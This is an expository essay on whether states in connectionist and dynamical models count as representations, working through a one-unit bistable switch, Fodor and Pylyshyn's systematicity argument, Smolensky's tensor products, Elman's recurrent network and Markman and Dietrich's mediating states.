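# What counts as a representation in connectionist and dynamical models

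## Networks, dynamical systems and the question of representation

In cognitive science, a mental representation is something inside a person, an animal or a machine that stands for something else, usually something outside. For example, a person who remembers where she left her keys can fetch them when they are out of sight because some state of her brain stands for their location and other processes use that state. Much of the science of mind relies on representations to explain abilities like this, but cognitive scientists and philosophers have never agreed on what makes an inner state count as one.

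Connectionist and dynamical models made the disagreement pressing. Connectionist models are networks of simple units that pass numbers to one another, and dynamical models are equations that describe how several quantities change together over time. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2002), in *Connectionism and the Mind*, date the return of network models to the early 1980s, when researchers proposed them as an alternative to models that manipulate symbols; interest in the dynamical approach grew across the 1990s. Neither kind of model needs to contain anything that looks like a sentence or a picture. Both contain numbers that rise and fall. Some researchers call some of those numbers representations, while others think the word adds nothing to the mathematics.

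### Units, weights and feedback

The units of a connectionist network are rough analogues of neurons. Each unit has an activation, a number that can change over time. The connections between units have numerical weights. Activity in the sending unit raises the receiving unit's activation if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. The network computes a unit's new activation by multiplying each incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adding the results, and passing the sum through an activation function, which usually squashes it into a fixed range such as 0 to 1.

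The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* distinguishes input units, which receive information from outside, output units, which hold the result, and hidden units, which lie in between. Training changes the weights gradually until the network gives the right outputs. Bechtel and Abrahamsen stress that weights and activations have different roles. The weights change slowly and equip the network to handle every input it was trained on, while the activations change with each input and reflect the current one. Most of the difficulty about representation starts with hidden activations, because nobody decides in advance what a hidden unit in a trained network will respond to.

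In a feedforward network, activity runs one way, from input to output, so with fixed weights the same input gives the same output regardless of earlier input. A recurrent network has connections that loop back, so its present state depends on past input as well as present input. After each word, Elman's well-known language network of 1991 copied the activations of its hidden units into "context units", which fed them back in along with the next word. Elman trained it to predict the next word in sentences with a vocabulary of 23 words, and it learned to favour a singular verb after a singular subject even when plural nouns stood in between. Without the loop, the network would have had no information about the subject when predicting the verb in such sentences.

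Feedback can also let a network settle on an answer gradually. Bechtel and Abrahamsen work through a model that McClelland published in 1981, in which 68 units store facts about the members of two invented gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. Each man has a hidden unit with two-way connections to the units for his name, age, schooling and so on. They activated the units for George's properties but deliberately gave the wrong age, so that the description fitted nobody. After 70 rounds of feedback, the network had moved toward the best available fits. The units for George and for Jim, who has the same properties, had activations of 0.31, and the unit for Al, who also matched three of the four clues, had an activation of 0.30.

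### State spaces and attractors

"Settling" has an exact meaning in dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems that change according to a rule. A system's state is the set of values its variables have at one moment. Its state space is the set of all the states the system could be in, with one dimension for each variable. A layer of 90 units has a 90-dimensional state space, and the pattern of activation across the layer at any moment is a single point in it. As the activations change, the point traces a path called a trajectory.

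Bechtel and Abrahamsen introduce the other terms with two populations of fish, predators and prey. When prey are plentiful, the predators multiply; then they eat too many of the prey, go hungry and decline, and the prey recover. In one version of the equations, the two populations cycle forever. Adding a term for what ecologists call friction makes the cycles shrink until the populations settle at one pair of values. That resting point is an attractor, because trajectories that start near it converge on it. Its basin of attraction is the set of all starting points from which the system converges on it. The system only approaches the attractor without ever reaching it, but in practice the difference soon becomes too small to matter. A system can have several attractors. After a small push that leaves it in the same basin, the system returns to where it was, but a push into another basin sends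 it to a different attractor, where it stays.

A recurrent network is a dynamical system in just this sense. A common way to write one down gives each unit i an activation x_i that changes at the rate

dx_i/dt = −x_i + f(Σ_j w_ij x_j + I_i)

Here f is the activation function, w_ij is the weight of the connection from unit j to unit i, and I_i is the external input. The term −x_i is a leak, which makes a unit's activation decay toward zero when it receives no input. The right-hand side depends only on the network's present state and input, so these determine how the state changes next, and that is all a dynamical system requires. Elman's network is also a dynamical system, though it updates in discrete steps, one word at a time.

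So it is a mistake to ask whether a recurrent model is a network or a dynamical system. Van Gelder and Port, who announced the dynamical approach in a 1995 collection they edited, presented it as fundamentally different from the computational approach, meaning models that manipulate symbols. Bechtel and Abrahamsen place connectionism awkwardly between the two, partly because in the popular feedforward networks only the learning of the weights unfolds over time. With recurrent networks, both sides can agree on every equation and still disagree about whether to describe some of the states as representing something.

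### Vehicle, content and consumer

It helps to distinguish a representation's vehicle, the item that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents or says is the case. In a written sentence, the ink is the vehicle, and the content may be that roses are red. The same vehicle can have different contents. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, points out that the letters "barn", which spell an English word, mean a child in Swedish. The same content can also have different vehicles, as when someone says aloud what she has just written.

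The vehicle of a representation need not be static. Shea imagines that walking depends on two rhythms, one for each leg, which run through brain, nerve and muscle. The difference in timing between the rhythms could be the vehicle of an instruction to speed up or slow down. He claims that dynamics alone do not rule out representations, though he does not claim that every dynamical system contains them.

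A state that has content can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who sees crumpled newspaper blowing along a street and takes it for a cat. The state in her head has the content that there is a cat, which is false. Philosophers call this misrepresentation, and most of them think that a theory of representation must leave room for it. A theory on which a state represents whatever happens to cause it leaves no room for it, because her state would then represent newspaper and be right.

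The consumer is the part of a system that uses a state to do something further. The idea is easiest to see in animal communication. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for different predators, and *Teleosemantics* describes hearers running into trees at a leopard call, looking up at an eagle call and looking down at a snake call. The caller is the producer and the hearer is the consumer. On the theory that chapter sets out, the hearers' response determines what the call means. Many philosophers apply the same scheme within a single brain, with one part as producer and another as consumer.

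A representational vehicle seems odd without a consumer, something that uses it. A tree's rings correlate with its age, and a forester can read the age off them, but Martínez (2025) observes in *Mental Representation* that nothing in the tree reads them, so they represent nothing to the tree. Bechtel and Abrahamsen make a similar point about cells in the frog's retina that neuroscientists call bug detectors. The name was supported by a finding about what caused the cells' activity, together with one about how that activity was used. Small bug-like shapes made the cells fire faster, and faster firing triggered the movements with which a frog catches bugs. Not everyone gives the consumer such a large role, and Shea's own theory fixes content without one.

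### A one-unit switch

All of these terms apply to a network with a single unit. The following example is an illustration, simple enough to work out completely. The unit's activation is x, it has a connection to itself with weight 2, and it receives an input I:

dx/dt = −x + tanh(2x + I)

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The leak pulls x toward zero, and the unit's feedback to itself pushes x away from zero. With no input, the two effects balance where x = tanh(2x), which is at 0 and at about ±0.957. The balance at 0 is unstable, so the slightest disturbance grows. The other two points are attractors. Every positive starting value leads to the upper one and every negative value to the lower, so 0 is the border between the two basins.

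Suppose the unit is in the lower state and a positive input arrives. A weak input shifts the resting point a little. With I = 0.5, for example, x climbs from −0.957 to about −0.80, stays there while the input lasts, and slides back when it stops. At an input of about 0.533 the lower resting point disappears, and above that value x climbs toward the upper state, but the switch takes time. An input of 1 takes about 2.2 units of time to bring x up to zero, and the unit's own feedback then carries x to the upper state even if the input stops. If the same input stops after 2 units, x has only reached about −0.18 and falls back. Negative inputs can switch the unit from the upper state to the lower one in the same way.

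Mathematicians know this behaviour well. *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) gives exact conditions for a single unit with a logistic activation function, which runs from 0 to 1. Such a unit can have two stable states only if its self-weight is greater than 4. Rewritten in that form, the switch has a self-weight of 8, and the paper's formula recovers inputs of −0.533 and +0.533 as the edges of the two-state region. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (2020) starts from the feedback loops of real neurons, whose two-state behaviour sets in when a single feedback parameter rises above 1, with the aim of building a version into artificial networks. *Bifurcation and Stability Analysis of Bistable Neuromodules* (2016) shows dependence on history by raising the parameters of a single model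 neuron and then lowering them again. Over a wide range of settings, the neuron's state depends on whether the parameters were rising or falling.

The switch can steer a simple agent that moves on a flat surface. A flash of light on the agent's right gives the unit a positive input and a flash on its left gives a negative one, each strong and long enough to flip the switch. The agent turns right when x is positive and left when x is negative. After a flash on the right, the input returns to zero but x stays near +0.957, so the agent keeps turning right until a flash on the left flips the switch. When the input is zero, the agent may therefore turn either way, depending on which side the last flash came from.

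### One bit about the flash

How closely does the state of the switch go with the side of the last flash? The usual measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For the side S and the sign X of the unit's state, it is

MI(S; X) = Σ p(s, x) log₂ [p(s, x) / (p(s) p(x))]

where the sum runs over all combinations of side and sign. If flashes are equally likely on either side and the switch never ends up in the wrong state, only two combinations ever occur, right with positive and left with negative, each with probability 1/2. If side and sign had nothing to do with each other, each combination would have probability 1/4. The ratio is therefore 2 in both cases, its logarithm to base 2 is 1, and the total is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 bit. That is as much as there is to know about which of two equally likely sides it was. If noise left the switch in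 the wrong state one time in ten, whichever the side, the figure would drop to about 0.53 bits, and if it were wrong half the time, to zero.

The state carries the full bit about the side, but this is not enough to make it a representation of the side, because mutual information is symmetrical. The side of the flash carries as much information about the switch as the switch carries about the flash, and nobody thinks that the flash represents the switch. Martínez lists the asymmetry of representation among the widely accepted constraints on any theory of it. The state also carries information about several things at once. The sign of x carries a full bit about the side of the flash and a full bit about the direction in which the agent is turning. If the lamp on the right happens to be the only one near a window, x also carries a bit about whether the last flash came from near a window. If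 the state has a content at all, something other than mutual information has to determine which of these it is.

### Does the switch represent the side of the flash?

Suppose x is resting at +0.957 after a flash on the right. Does that stable state represent the last flash as having been on the right?

There is a case for calling the state a representation. It correlates with the side of the flash, outlasts the flash, and is used in steering. It even seems able to be wrong, since electrical noise could flip the switch and send the agent turning toward a place where there was no light. But one might also say that the equation already explains every movement the agent makes, and that we call one of its solutions a "representation" because we, as observers, know about the lamp. Van Gelder made this argument about the arms of a steam-engine governor.

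Martínez separates the question of whether a state is a representation from the question of what its content is, since the two are easily confused. The switch raises both. Even if its state represents something, the content could be "the last flash was on the right", or it could be "turn right", which is an instruction and cannot be false in the way that a report can. It could also be only that the last input strong and long enough to flip the switch was positive. What counts as a mistake depends on which content it has. If a flash on the left is too short to flip the switch, the state is wrong on the first reading but correct on the last.

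These questions about a toy model matter because they also arise in the science of real minds. As Shea notes, psychologists dispute whether infants represent what other people believe or merely keep track of what they do, and such disputes can continue after the researchers agree on what the infants respond to and how they behave. The researchers lack a theory of which states are representations and what they represent, given those facts. If the theory is too permissive, there will be representations nearly everywhere, and finding them in brains will be no great discovery. A theory that is too strict may exclude states that neuroscientists rely on in their explanations.

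Trained networks make the problem especially awkward because researchers can inspect their hidden activations and correlate them with almost anything. Someone who can tell from x which side the last flash was on has found the one bit. Whether she has also found a representation depends on what more, if anything, a representation requires. The same is true for someone who can read a property of the world from the hidden state of a much larger network.

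## The strictest view: representations are symbols with parts

One view of what a representation needs besides correlation is based on how computers work. A program stores symbols, combines them into longer expressions, and applies rules that depend on how those expressions are put together. In *Physical symbol systems* (1980), Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, hypothesized that the symbols people use every day are of this kind. Philosophers call models built on this idea classical. On the classical view, thinking requires representations that have parts, as sentences do.

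### Newell's definition of designation

Newell called the relation between a symbol and the thing it stands for "designation". Bechtel's *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* quotes his definition, on which one thing designates another for a given process if, when the process takes the first as input, what it does depends on the second. For example, a program that prints parcel labels reads only a line of text in a file, but what it prints depends on where the customer lives. For printing, having the address is as good as having the customer's house. Newell called this "action at a distance" and thought it made symbols symbolic.

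Taken alone, the definition is very weak. Whether a lock turns depends on the shape of the key, which depends on how the locksmith set the cutting machine. The key therefore designates the machine's setting, relative to the lock. The one-unit switch also meets the definition. The steering takes x as input, and the direction the agent turns depends on both the side of the last flash and the sign of the last effective input to the unit, so x designates both. It is also unclear what the definition implies when noise flips the switch. The steering then no longer depends on the flash, and one could conclude either that x designates the flash wrongly or that it has stopped designating it.

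A further requirement rules out the key. The teaching handout *Lecture 2 Quotes* reproduces Newell and Herbert Simon's definition of symbols as physical patterns that can occur as components of larger expressions. Keys do not combine into anything whose meaning depends on theirs. This combinatorial requirement gives the classical view most of its strength, and the view's defenders used it to argue against connectionism.

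### What Fodor and Pylyshyn required

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, defined classical models by two claims. The first is that mental representations have a combinatorial syntax and semantics. Some representations are atomic, while others are molecular and have other representations as parts. The meaning of a molecular representation depends on what its parts mean and how they are arranged. The second claim is that mental processes are sensitive to this structure. For example, a classical machine can have a rule that produces P from anything of the form P&Q, however long and complicated P is.

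They meant both claims literally. If the symbol A is part of the symbol A&B, some physical relation in the brain must correspond to "part of", and that relation must help cause what the system does next.

Their example compares two machines that infer A from A&B. Whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on the classical machine's tape, the machine writes P. The mark "A&B" contains the mark "A". The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A&B" with a connection to a node labelled "A", so activity in the first excites the second. The label "A&B" has parts, but the node does not. Swapping the labels would not change how the network runs, because only the connections affect what it does. Spreading a node over many units gives it physical parts, but that does not make those parts meaningful.

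Fodor and Pylyshyn recognized that connectionists, like themselves, believed in representations. They objected to the kind of representation connectionists proposed, but did not deny that connectionist nodes represent things. The classical view is therefore strict about which representations can support thought, but someone who accepts it can still grant that simpler systems have states with content.

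### The arguments from productivity and systematicity

The older of their two main arguments starts from productivity, the apparent fact that there is no limit to the number of thoughts a person could have:

1. A speaker can, in principle, understand indefinitely many sentences and think the thoughts they express.
2. A mind has only finite means for doing this.
3. Finite means can yield indefinitely many representations only by building complex ones out of simpler ones, over and over.
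4. So mental representations have parts.

Connectionists mostly rejected the claim that the capacity is unlimited. Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out how badly people cope with "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people run out of memory on such sentences, and that more time or a pencil and paper often improves performance. People have no trouble with the nursery-rhyme sentence that runs from a dog through a cat and a rat to the house that Jack built, which is recursive too. But they could not prove that the underlying capacity is unlimited, and they offered a second argument that does without that assumption:

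1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. If the two thoughts have the same parts, and the same rules combine those parts, then a mind that can form one can form the other.
4. If each thought is a separate node, nothing about having one node implies having the other.
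5. So mental representations have parts, and the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thought.

Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast knowing a language with memorizing a phrase book. A tourist can learn from a phrase book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without learning how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like that. Inference is systematic as well. Anyone who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store", and from the same sentence with four people in it, can also infer it when there are three. A network, they argue, could easily have such a gap, or could even draw the inference only from premises it acquired on a Tuesday.

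They extend the first premise to animals. An animal that can learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle can presumably also learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger. They acknowledge that this is a bet and offer no data for it. The human case is stronger, although people who think in a language have had a lot of practice with sentences, which might explain some of the systematicity.

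A connectionist could build every network with both nodes. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that this stipulates systematicity without explaining it, since some mechanism must still ensure that any network with one node gets the other. The reply is fair, but the same objection applies to classical models. Suppose a classical grammar allows only "John" before the verb and only "the girl" after it. Its sentences have parts, and its rules are sensitive to structure, but it generates "John loves the girl" and not "the girl loves John". Having parts makes systematicity easy to get but doesn't guarantee it. The classicist must add that minds have grammars in which the same words can fill both positions, and explain why.

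Most of the connectionist replies challenged the assumption that a network's representations are atomic. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had made many attempts to represent structure in networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* holds that the 1988 argument fails, but that the networks critics have offered as counterexamples do not refute its conclusion.

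### Elman's regions of state space

In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) trained the next-word network described earlier, partly to find out whether a network without built-in symbols could learn to handle clauses inside clauses. Each word was a string of 26 digits with a single 1, so nothing in the input marked a word as a noun or verb, or as singular or plural.

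Elman trained the network in four phases, each with five passes through 10,000 sentences. The share of sentences with relative clauses rose from none in the first phase to a quarter, a half and then three quarters. In pilot work, the network had failed to learn when it got the full range of sentences from the start. After training, he froze the weights and tested the network on new sentences. Since several words can usually come next, he compared its outputs with the probabilities of the possible next words. The average cosine between the two was 0.852, where 1 would be perfect agreement in direction. After "boys who Mary chases", the network predicted a verb and not a noun. "Chases" normally needs an object after it, but here the object, "boys", had already appeared.

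To see how the network did this, Elman recorded the activations of its 70 hidden units after each word and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in state space along which the activity varies most. The second component encoded whether the main subject was singular or plural. The trajectories for "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy" stayed apart along this direction through the relative clause and came together at the main verb, after which the subject's number was no longer needed. On a plane defined by two other components, subject nouns lay in a different region from object nouns, and verbs that need an object were displaced from those that cannot take one. A relative clause traced the same pattern as a main clause, shifted to one side. The pattern shifted again with each further embedding, but this scheme degraded after about three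 levels.

Elman later drew the general conclusion, in *Language as a dynamical system*, that representations are regions of state space and that rules are part of the dynamics that move the system between them. The network's state after "boy" always reflects the words before it, so "boy" as a subject and "boy" as an object put the network in different states. The network has no stored symbol for "boy" that it fetches and puts into a sentence. In his 1991 paper, Elman compared words to the numbers of a combination lock. Each number moves the lock into a new state, and its effect depends on the numbers before it.

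This is good evidence that a network can learn to track grammatical structure with states that are not strings of symbols, but it is weaker evidence against Fodor and Pylyshyn. The training sentences came from a grammar in which every noun could be a subject or an object, which may be why the network treated nouns alike in both roles. A classicist can object that if the grammar had barred some nouns from one of these roles, the network would have learned the same restriction. Elman says he tested generalization only in a limited way. He also identified the grammatical roles from the hidden states but did not alter those states to see whether the predictions changed. Three levels of embedding is also well short of unlimited, though it is fairly close to what people can manage.

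### Tensor products, worked with numbers

Paul Smolensky proposed a more explicit way to put structure into a network. Give every item a vector, give every role a vector, bind an item to its role by multiplying each number in one by each number in the other, and add up the results. Suppose that John is (1, 2) and Mary is (3, 1), while the agent role is (0.6, 0.8) and the patient role is (−0.8, 0.6). For "John loves Mary", leaving the verb aside, John as agent gives a matrix with the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.6). Mary as patient gives (−2.4, 1.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Their sum is

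(−1.8, 2.6)
(0.4, 2.2)

Four units could hold these four numbers as their activations. No entry, row or column is John's vector or Mary's. But multiplying the matrix by the agent role recovers John exactly:

−1.8 × 0.6 + 2.6 × 0.8 = 1
0.4 × 0.6 + 2.2 × 0.8 = 2

Multiplying by the patient role gives (3, 1), which is Mary. The recovery is exact because the two role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. If the patient role were (1, 0), multiplying by the agent role would return (2.8, 2.6), which is John with some of Mary mixed in.

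Exchanging the names in the same multiplications and additions gives a matrix for "Mary loves John" with the rows (1, 3) and (−1, 2), and multiplying this matrix by the agent role returns Mary. A network that can bind any name to any role can therefore form both thoughts if it can form either. The tensor scheme uses John's vector in both "John as agent" and "John as patient". This improves on a scheme that Fodor and Pylyshyn had criticized, in which the two are separate features with nothing in common.

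### Are the parts really there?

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) answered that such parts are not really present. When a classical machine writes "John loves Mary", it also writes "John", and that mark can have effects. When the four units hold the matrix, none of them has to be in the state that stands for John alone. One can calculate John's vector from the matrix, but only states that actually occur can be causes, so in their view a part that exists only in the calculation cannot explain what the network does.

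They also objected that systematicity has to follow from a theory as a matter of law, whereas a modeller can wire up a tensor network to be systematic or not. Hadley, a critic at Simon Fraser University, noted that if their analysis is correct, it is doubtful that any existing connectionist system would do better than Smolensky's. The grammar with the gap makes it doubtful that classical systems do much better either.

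The reply to the complaint about causes is that John's vector does affect the matrix, and separately from Mary's. If John's vector changes from (1, 2) to (2, 2), the top row of the matrix becomes (−1.2, 3.4). Multiplying the matrix by the agent role now returns (2, 2), while multiplying it by the patient role still returns (3, 1). A later layer whose weights match the agent role would respond to the change in John's vector and not to Mary's vector at all. According to Bechtel, van Gelder argued along these lines in 1990 that representations whose parts are only implicit might still have the advantages of having parts.

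A harder problem is that the matrix can be divided into parts in more than one way. With the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same four numbers break up into the items (−1.8, 0.4) and (2.6, 2.2), which don't represent anyone. Whether the matrix contains John and Mary rather than these two items seems to depend on how the rest of the network uses it. If later layers multiply the matrix by the agent and patient roles, John and Mary are the parts that affect later processing. Otherwise, Fodor and McLaughlin are right that these parts exist only in our description of the matrix.

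Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, describes a later version in which Smolensky's vectors encode classical trees, and argues that this version fails too. *Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma, in which a network that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate as a theory of the mind, while one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is no alternative to the classical view. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) had already observed that it was generally unclear whether existing models met the challenge. Part of the trouble is that nobody agreed on what counts as implementing. If any network whose parts can be recovered and used is classical, the classicists are right, but their view is then much less strict than the one Fodor and Pylyshyn defended.

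### Comparisons and antonyms

Markman and Dietrich (2000), in *In Defense of Representation*, argued for parts from different evidence. They were not strict classicists, since they thought that discrete parts are optional for internal states and that many cognitive processes do without them. But they also thought that some tasks require them. People who compare a car with a motorcycle can say what the two share, such as wheels and engines, and how they differ, such as in the number of wheels. The networks of the time typically compared two vectors by their dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. This gives a single number that measures how similar the vectors are but doesn't show what they share or how they differ.

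Antonyms illustrate the problem. Landauer and Dumais built a model that placed words in a space of about 300 dimensions according to the contexts in which they appeared. By choosing the nearest word, it did about as well as a foreign speaker of English on a synonym test. Markman and Dietrich pointed out that this method would not work for antonyms, because the nearest word is a synonym and the farthest is irrelevant. "Up", for example, is much closer to "down" than to "giraffe".

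The argument works against a system that can only take dot products, but a vector contains more information than its dot product with another vector. Suppose "up" is (3, 1, 0), "down" is (3, −1, 0) and "giraffe" is (0, 0, 3). The dot product of "up" with "down" is 8, and with "giraffe" it is 0, as Markman and Dietrich would expect. But subtracting "down" from "up" gives (0, 2, 0), which shows that they differ only in the second dimension. Reversing the sign of the second entry in "up" turns it into "down", and an ordinary layer of weights can do this. The task therefore requires access to separate dimensions but not discrete symbols.

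Another of their findings comes from Tversky and Gati's work on similarity. People judged two things more similar if they matched exactly on one dimension than if they were close on both. A continuous measure can give this result too. If it adds the square roots of the differences, a pair that matches on one dimension and differs by 2 on the other scores about 1.41, while a pair that differs by 1 on each scores 2 and so counts as less similar. Again, the measure has to treat the dimensions separately.

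The practical side of the argument is out of date, because current language models use vectors to supply antonyms and list the differences between cars and motorcycles on request. They also have to bind items together, which is harder. A model that reads "Ann loves pie and Tim loves jam" must keep Ann with the pie to answer "Who loves pie?" In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) changed the internal states of several language models to find out how they retrieve the right name. With short lists, the models relied largely on position, in effect retrieving the name in the first pair. As the list grew, position became unreliable for the middle pairs, and the models supplemented it with two other mechanisms. One used the associated word, and the other pointed directly to the name. A classical machine with a table of pairs would not need this combination of mechanisms.

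Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on a thoroughly classical task. It read short programs in which variables took their values from other variables, and had to trace a chain of these assignments back to a number. Early in training it guessed, then it relied on a shortcut that favoured assignments near the start of the program, and later it learned to follow the chains. Interventions on its internal states indicated that it used the vectors at different positions in the text as a memory with addresses, and moved information between them.

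This network started without variables but learned something that serves many of the same functions. That counts against the claim that a network must start with symbols to bind one thing to another. The result supports the claim that binding requires separable parts fairly well, provided that a part can be a direction in state space that later processing uses and need not be a token on a tape. Still, success at these tasks does not show that the models are systematic throughout, and a classicist may say that the second network has simply learned to implement a symbol system.

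### The verdict on the switch

The switch has no such parts. When x rests at +0.957 after a flash on the right, no component of that state stands for the flash or for the right. The steering responds to the sign of x, which has no structure for a rule to be sensitive to. By Fodor and Pylyshyn's standard, the switch has no language of thought and cannot serve as a model of thinking.

x may still represent something. Classical theories also have atomic symbols, but those can occur in larger expressions, and x never does. Adding a second switch that stores whether the last flash was bright or dim would change this a little. The agent would then have four combined states, and the side would contribute to each in the same way. But without something like roles, the agent still could not distinguish a flash on the left followed by one on the right from the same two flashes in the opposite order.

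The single switch has a trace of systematicity. With no input, a self-weight greater than 1 creates both resting states at once, so an agent built this way that can store "right" can also store "left". This is because the equation is symmetrical, not because the states share parts. A classicist would say that the symmetry explains only this one pair of states, and not the thousands of other pairs that a mind has.

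## The weakest view, and why it finds representations in almost every theory

The most permissive definitions do not require a representation to have parts. The loosest counts any inner state that recurs and accompanies some regularity in behaviour. A more demanding definition also requires the state to carry information about the world and the system to use it.

Requiring information and use makes a difference if the switch is rewired. Suppose someone disconnects the unit from the agent's light sensors and connects it to a timer that flips it every ten seconds. The agent still turns right when x is positive and left when x is negative, so both states recur and are regularly linked to behaviour. On the loosest definition they are still representations, although the sign of x no longer carries any information about the flashes. That definition would also count every phase of a breathing rhythm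 as a representation. The version that requires information and use is more plausible, and Markman and Dietrich worked it out in detail.

### Mediating states

They called an internal state of this kind a "mediating state". They wanted a category broad enough for people on both sides of the dispute to accept. If some ornithologists denied that there were eagles, they suggested, it would help to get them to agree that there were birds, and then to argue about what the birds were like. Mediating states are the birds. A system has them if it meets four conditions:

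1. The system has internal states that change, and some of them are goal states.
2. It has an environment, which also changes.
3. Information flows both ways, from the environment to the internal states and from the system back out to the environment.
4. Processes inside the system act on the internal states and respond to them, and this allows the system to satisfy its goals.

The last condition is meant to exclude states that merely carry information. A sunburn carries information about time spent in the sun, but the body does not use the burn to pursue a goal. Markman and Dietrich also meant to exclude eardrum movements, but this example is less convincing because hearing depends on them.

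Their simplest example is a thermostat. It contains a strip of two metals that bends as the temperature of the room changes. The bending switches the heater on or off, and the heater changes the temperature. The thermostat's goal is a certain temperature, but nothing inside the device has to know or state that goal. All four conditions hold, so the curvature of the strip is a mediating state.

The thermostat can apparently make mistakes too. If someone holds a match under it in a freezing room, it behaves as if the room were hot, but it is hard to say why this is a mistake. Markman and Dietrich started from the philosopher Fred Dretske's definition, which says that a state carries the information that something is so only if the probability of its being so, given the state, is 1. A state that meets this standard cannot be wrong. To make room for error, they distinguished levels. When someone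 wakes at night and mistakes a heap of clothes for her dog, low-level states in her visual system respond to edges and patches that really are there. Her judgment that there is a dog depends on those states but is less reliable, so it can be false.

A thermostat has no higher level. Its strip bends because it is hot, so the bend is correct about the strip's own temperature. The strip is in error only if it is supposed to indicate the temperature of the room rather than that of the air next to it, and the four conditions don't settle which. Markman and Dietrich would probably not object, because they said repeatedly that they were not offering a theory of content. They compared themselves to Mendel, who worked out what genes do without knowing their DNA sequences.

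In a December 2000 article, Markman and Dietrich gave different conditions: elements that do the representing, something they represent, relations that determine how the elements come to stand for it, and processes that use the information. This version is looser because it requires no goals or feedback. But it also assumes that one thing stands for another, which a definition of representation ought to explain, so the earlier version is the better one to test.

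### Five optional properties

Markman and Dietrich thought that most attacks on representation were really attacks on one of five optional properties of mediating states: being enduring, discrete, compositional (built from parts that fill roles), abstract, or governed by rules. For each property, they argued that some processes need it and others do without it.

The sea slug *Aplysia* withdraws its gill when something touches it, but the reflex weakens if the touches continue and recovers when they stop. It weakens because a neuron releases less and less transmitter, and the amount released sets the strength of the reflex. The slug needs only the current level of transmitter and keeps no separate record of earlier touches. An animal or network that learns needs something longer-lasting, such as a network's weights.

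The dispute about rules concerned how infants learn to walk. Very young infants make stepping movements when someone holds them upright, then stop, and start again months later. Developmental theories had described this as a sequence of stages. The psychologists Esther Thelen and Linda Smith pointed out that the steps return when the infant is in water, and that putting small weights on a younger infant's legs stops them. Heavier legs seem to explain the change better than the acquisition of a rule does. Grammar seems to fit rules better. Baseball announcers say a batter "flied out", not "flew out", because this verb comes from the noun "fly", and English speakers give verbs made from nouns the regular ending. If the announcers relied on resemblance to the familiar verb "fly", they would say "flew out".

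Representations also vary in how abstract they are. In a well-known reasoning task, people see cards showing A, 4, 7 and J and must test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. Nearly everyone turns over the A, but few turn over the 4, which could also break the rule. People do much better with familiar rules about what someone is allowed to do, so they can't be relying only on an abstract schema that works for any content.

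The hardest case concerns structure. Renée Baillargeon showed infants a toy car that rolled down a ramp, passed behind a screen and came out on the other side. When they had lost interest, she placed a block either behind the track or on it, lowered the screen and let the car roll again. The infants looked longer when the block had been on the track, where it should have stopped the car. Thelen and Smith suggested that the infants' visual systems had come to expect a trajectory through a state space, and that the impossible event departed from it. Markman and Dietrich replied that a block behind the track changes the trajectory too. They thought the infant must store the relation between block and track, since this would explain why only one change is surprising. Their reply shows that the dynamical account was incomplete, but it doesn't show that completing the account requires a structure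 with roles.

According to Markman and Dietrich, critics of representation find a process that does not need one of these properties, conclude that no process needs it, treat the property as essential to representation, and then reject representation altogether. They called this a hasty generalization. The criticism is fair to an opponent who shows that toddlers don't follow rules for walking and concludes that nobody follows rules for anything. It is less fair to van Gelder, who denied that the arms of the steam-engine governor represent anything, even in the weakest sense.

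### The information inequality

Markman and Dietrich also claimed that almost everyone in psychology and artificial intelligence already accepts mediating states. A short mathematical argument shows why they are so hard to reject. Let E be the state of the environment, X the inner state of an agent and B its later behaviour. Suppose that E affects B only through X, and that nothing else links E and B. Then someone who already knows X learns nothing more about E from B.

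The information that X and B together carry about E can be added up in either order:

I(X,B; E) = I(X; E) + I(B; E | X)

I(X,B; E) = I(B; E) + I(X; E | B)

The term I(B; E | X) is the information that B adds about E for someone who already knows X, which is zero by assumption. Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives

I(X; E) = I(B; E) + I(X; E | B)

Mutual information is never negative, so the last term is at least zero, and therefore

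I(X; E) ≥ I(B; E)

The inner state carries at least as much information about the environment as the behaviour does. Suppose noise leaves the switch in the wrong state one time in ten, and the steering independently goes against the switch one time in ten. The state then carries about 0.53 bits about the side of the last flash, as before. The direction of turning matches the side 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so it carries about 0.32 bits.

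The rest of the argument takes a few steps:

1. Adapted behaviour usually varies with the circumstances, so it carries some information about them.
2. Suppose a theory explains this by saying that the circumstances affect behaviour only through inner states.
3. By the inequality, those inner states carry at least as much information about the circumstances as the behaviour does.
4. The inner states produce behaviour that serves the system's goals and changes its surroundings, so the system uses the information.
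5. The theory therefore posits mediating states, whatever its author calls them.

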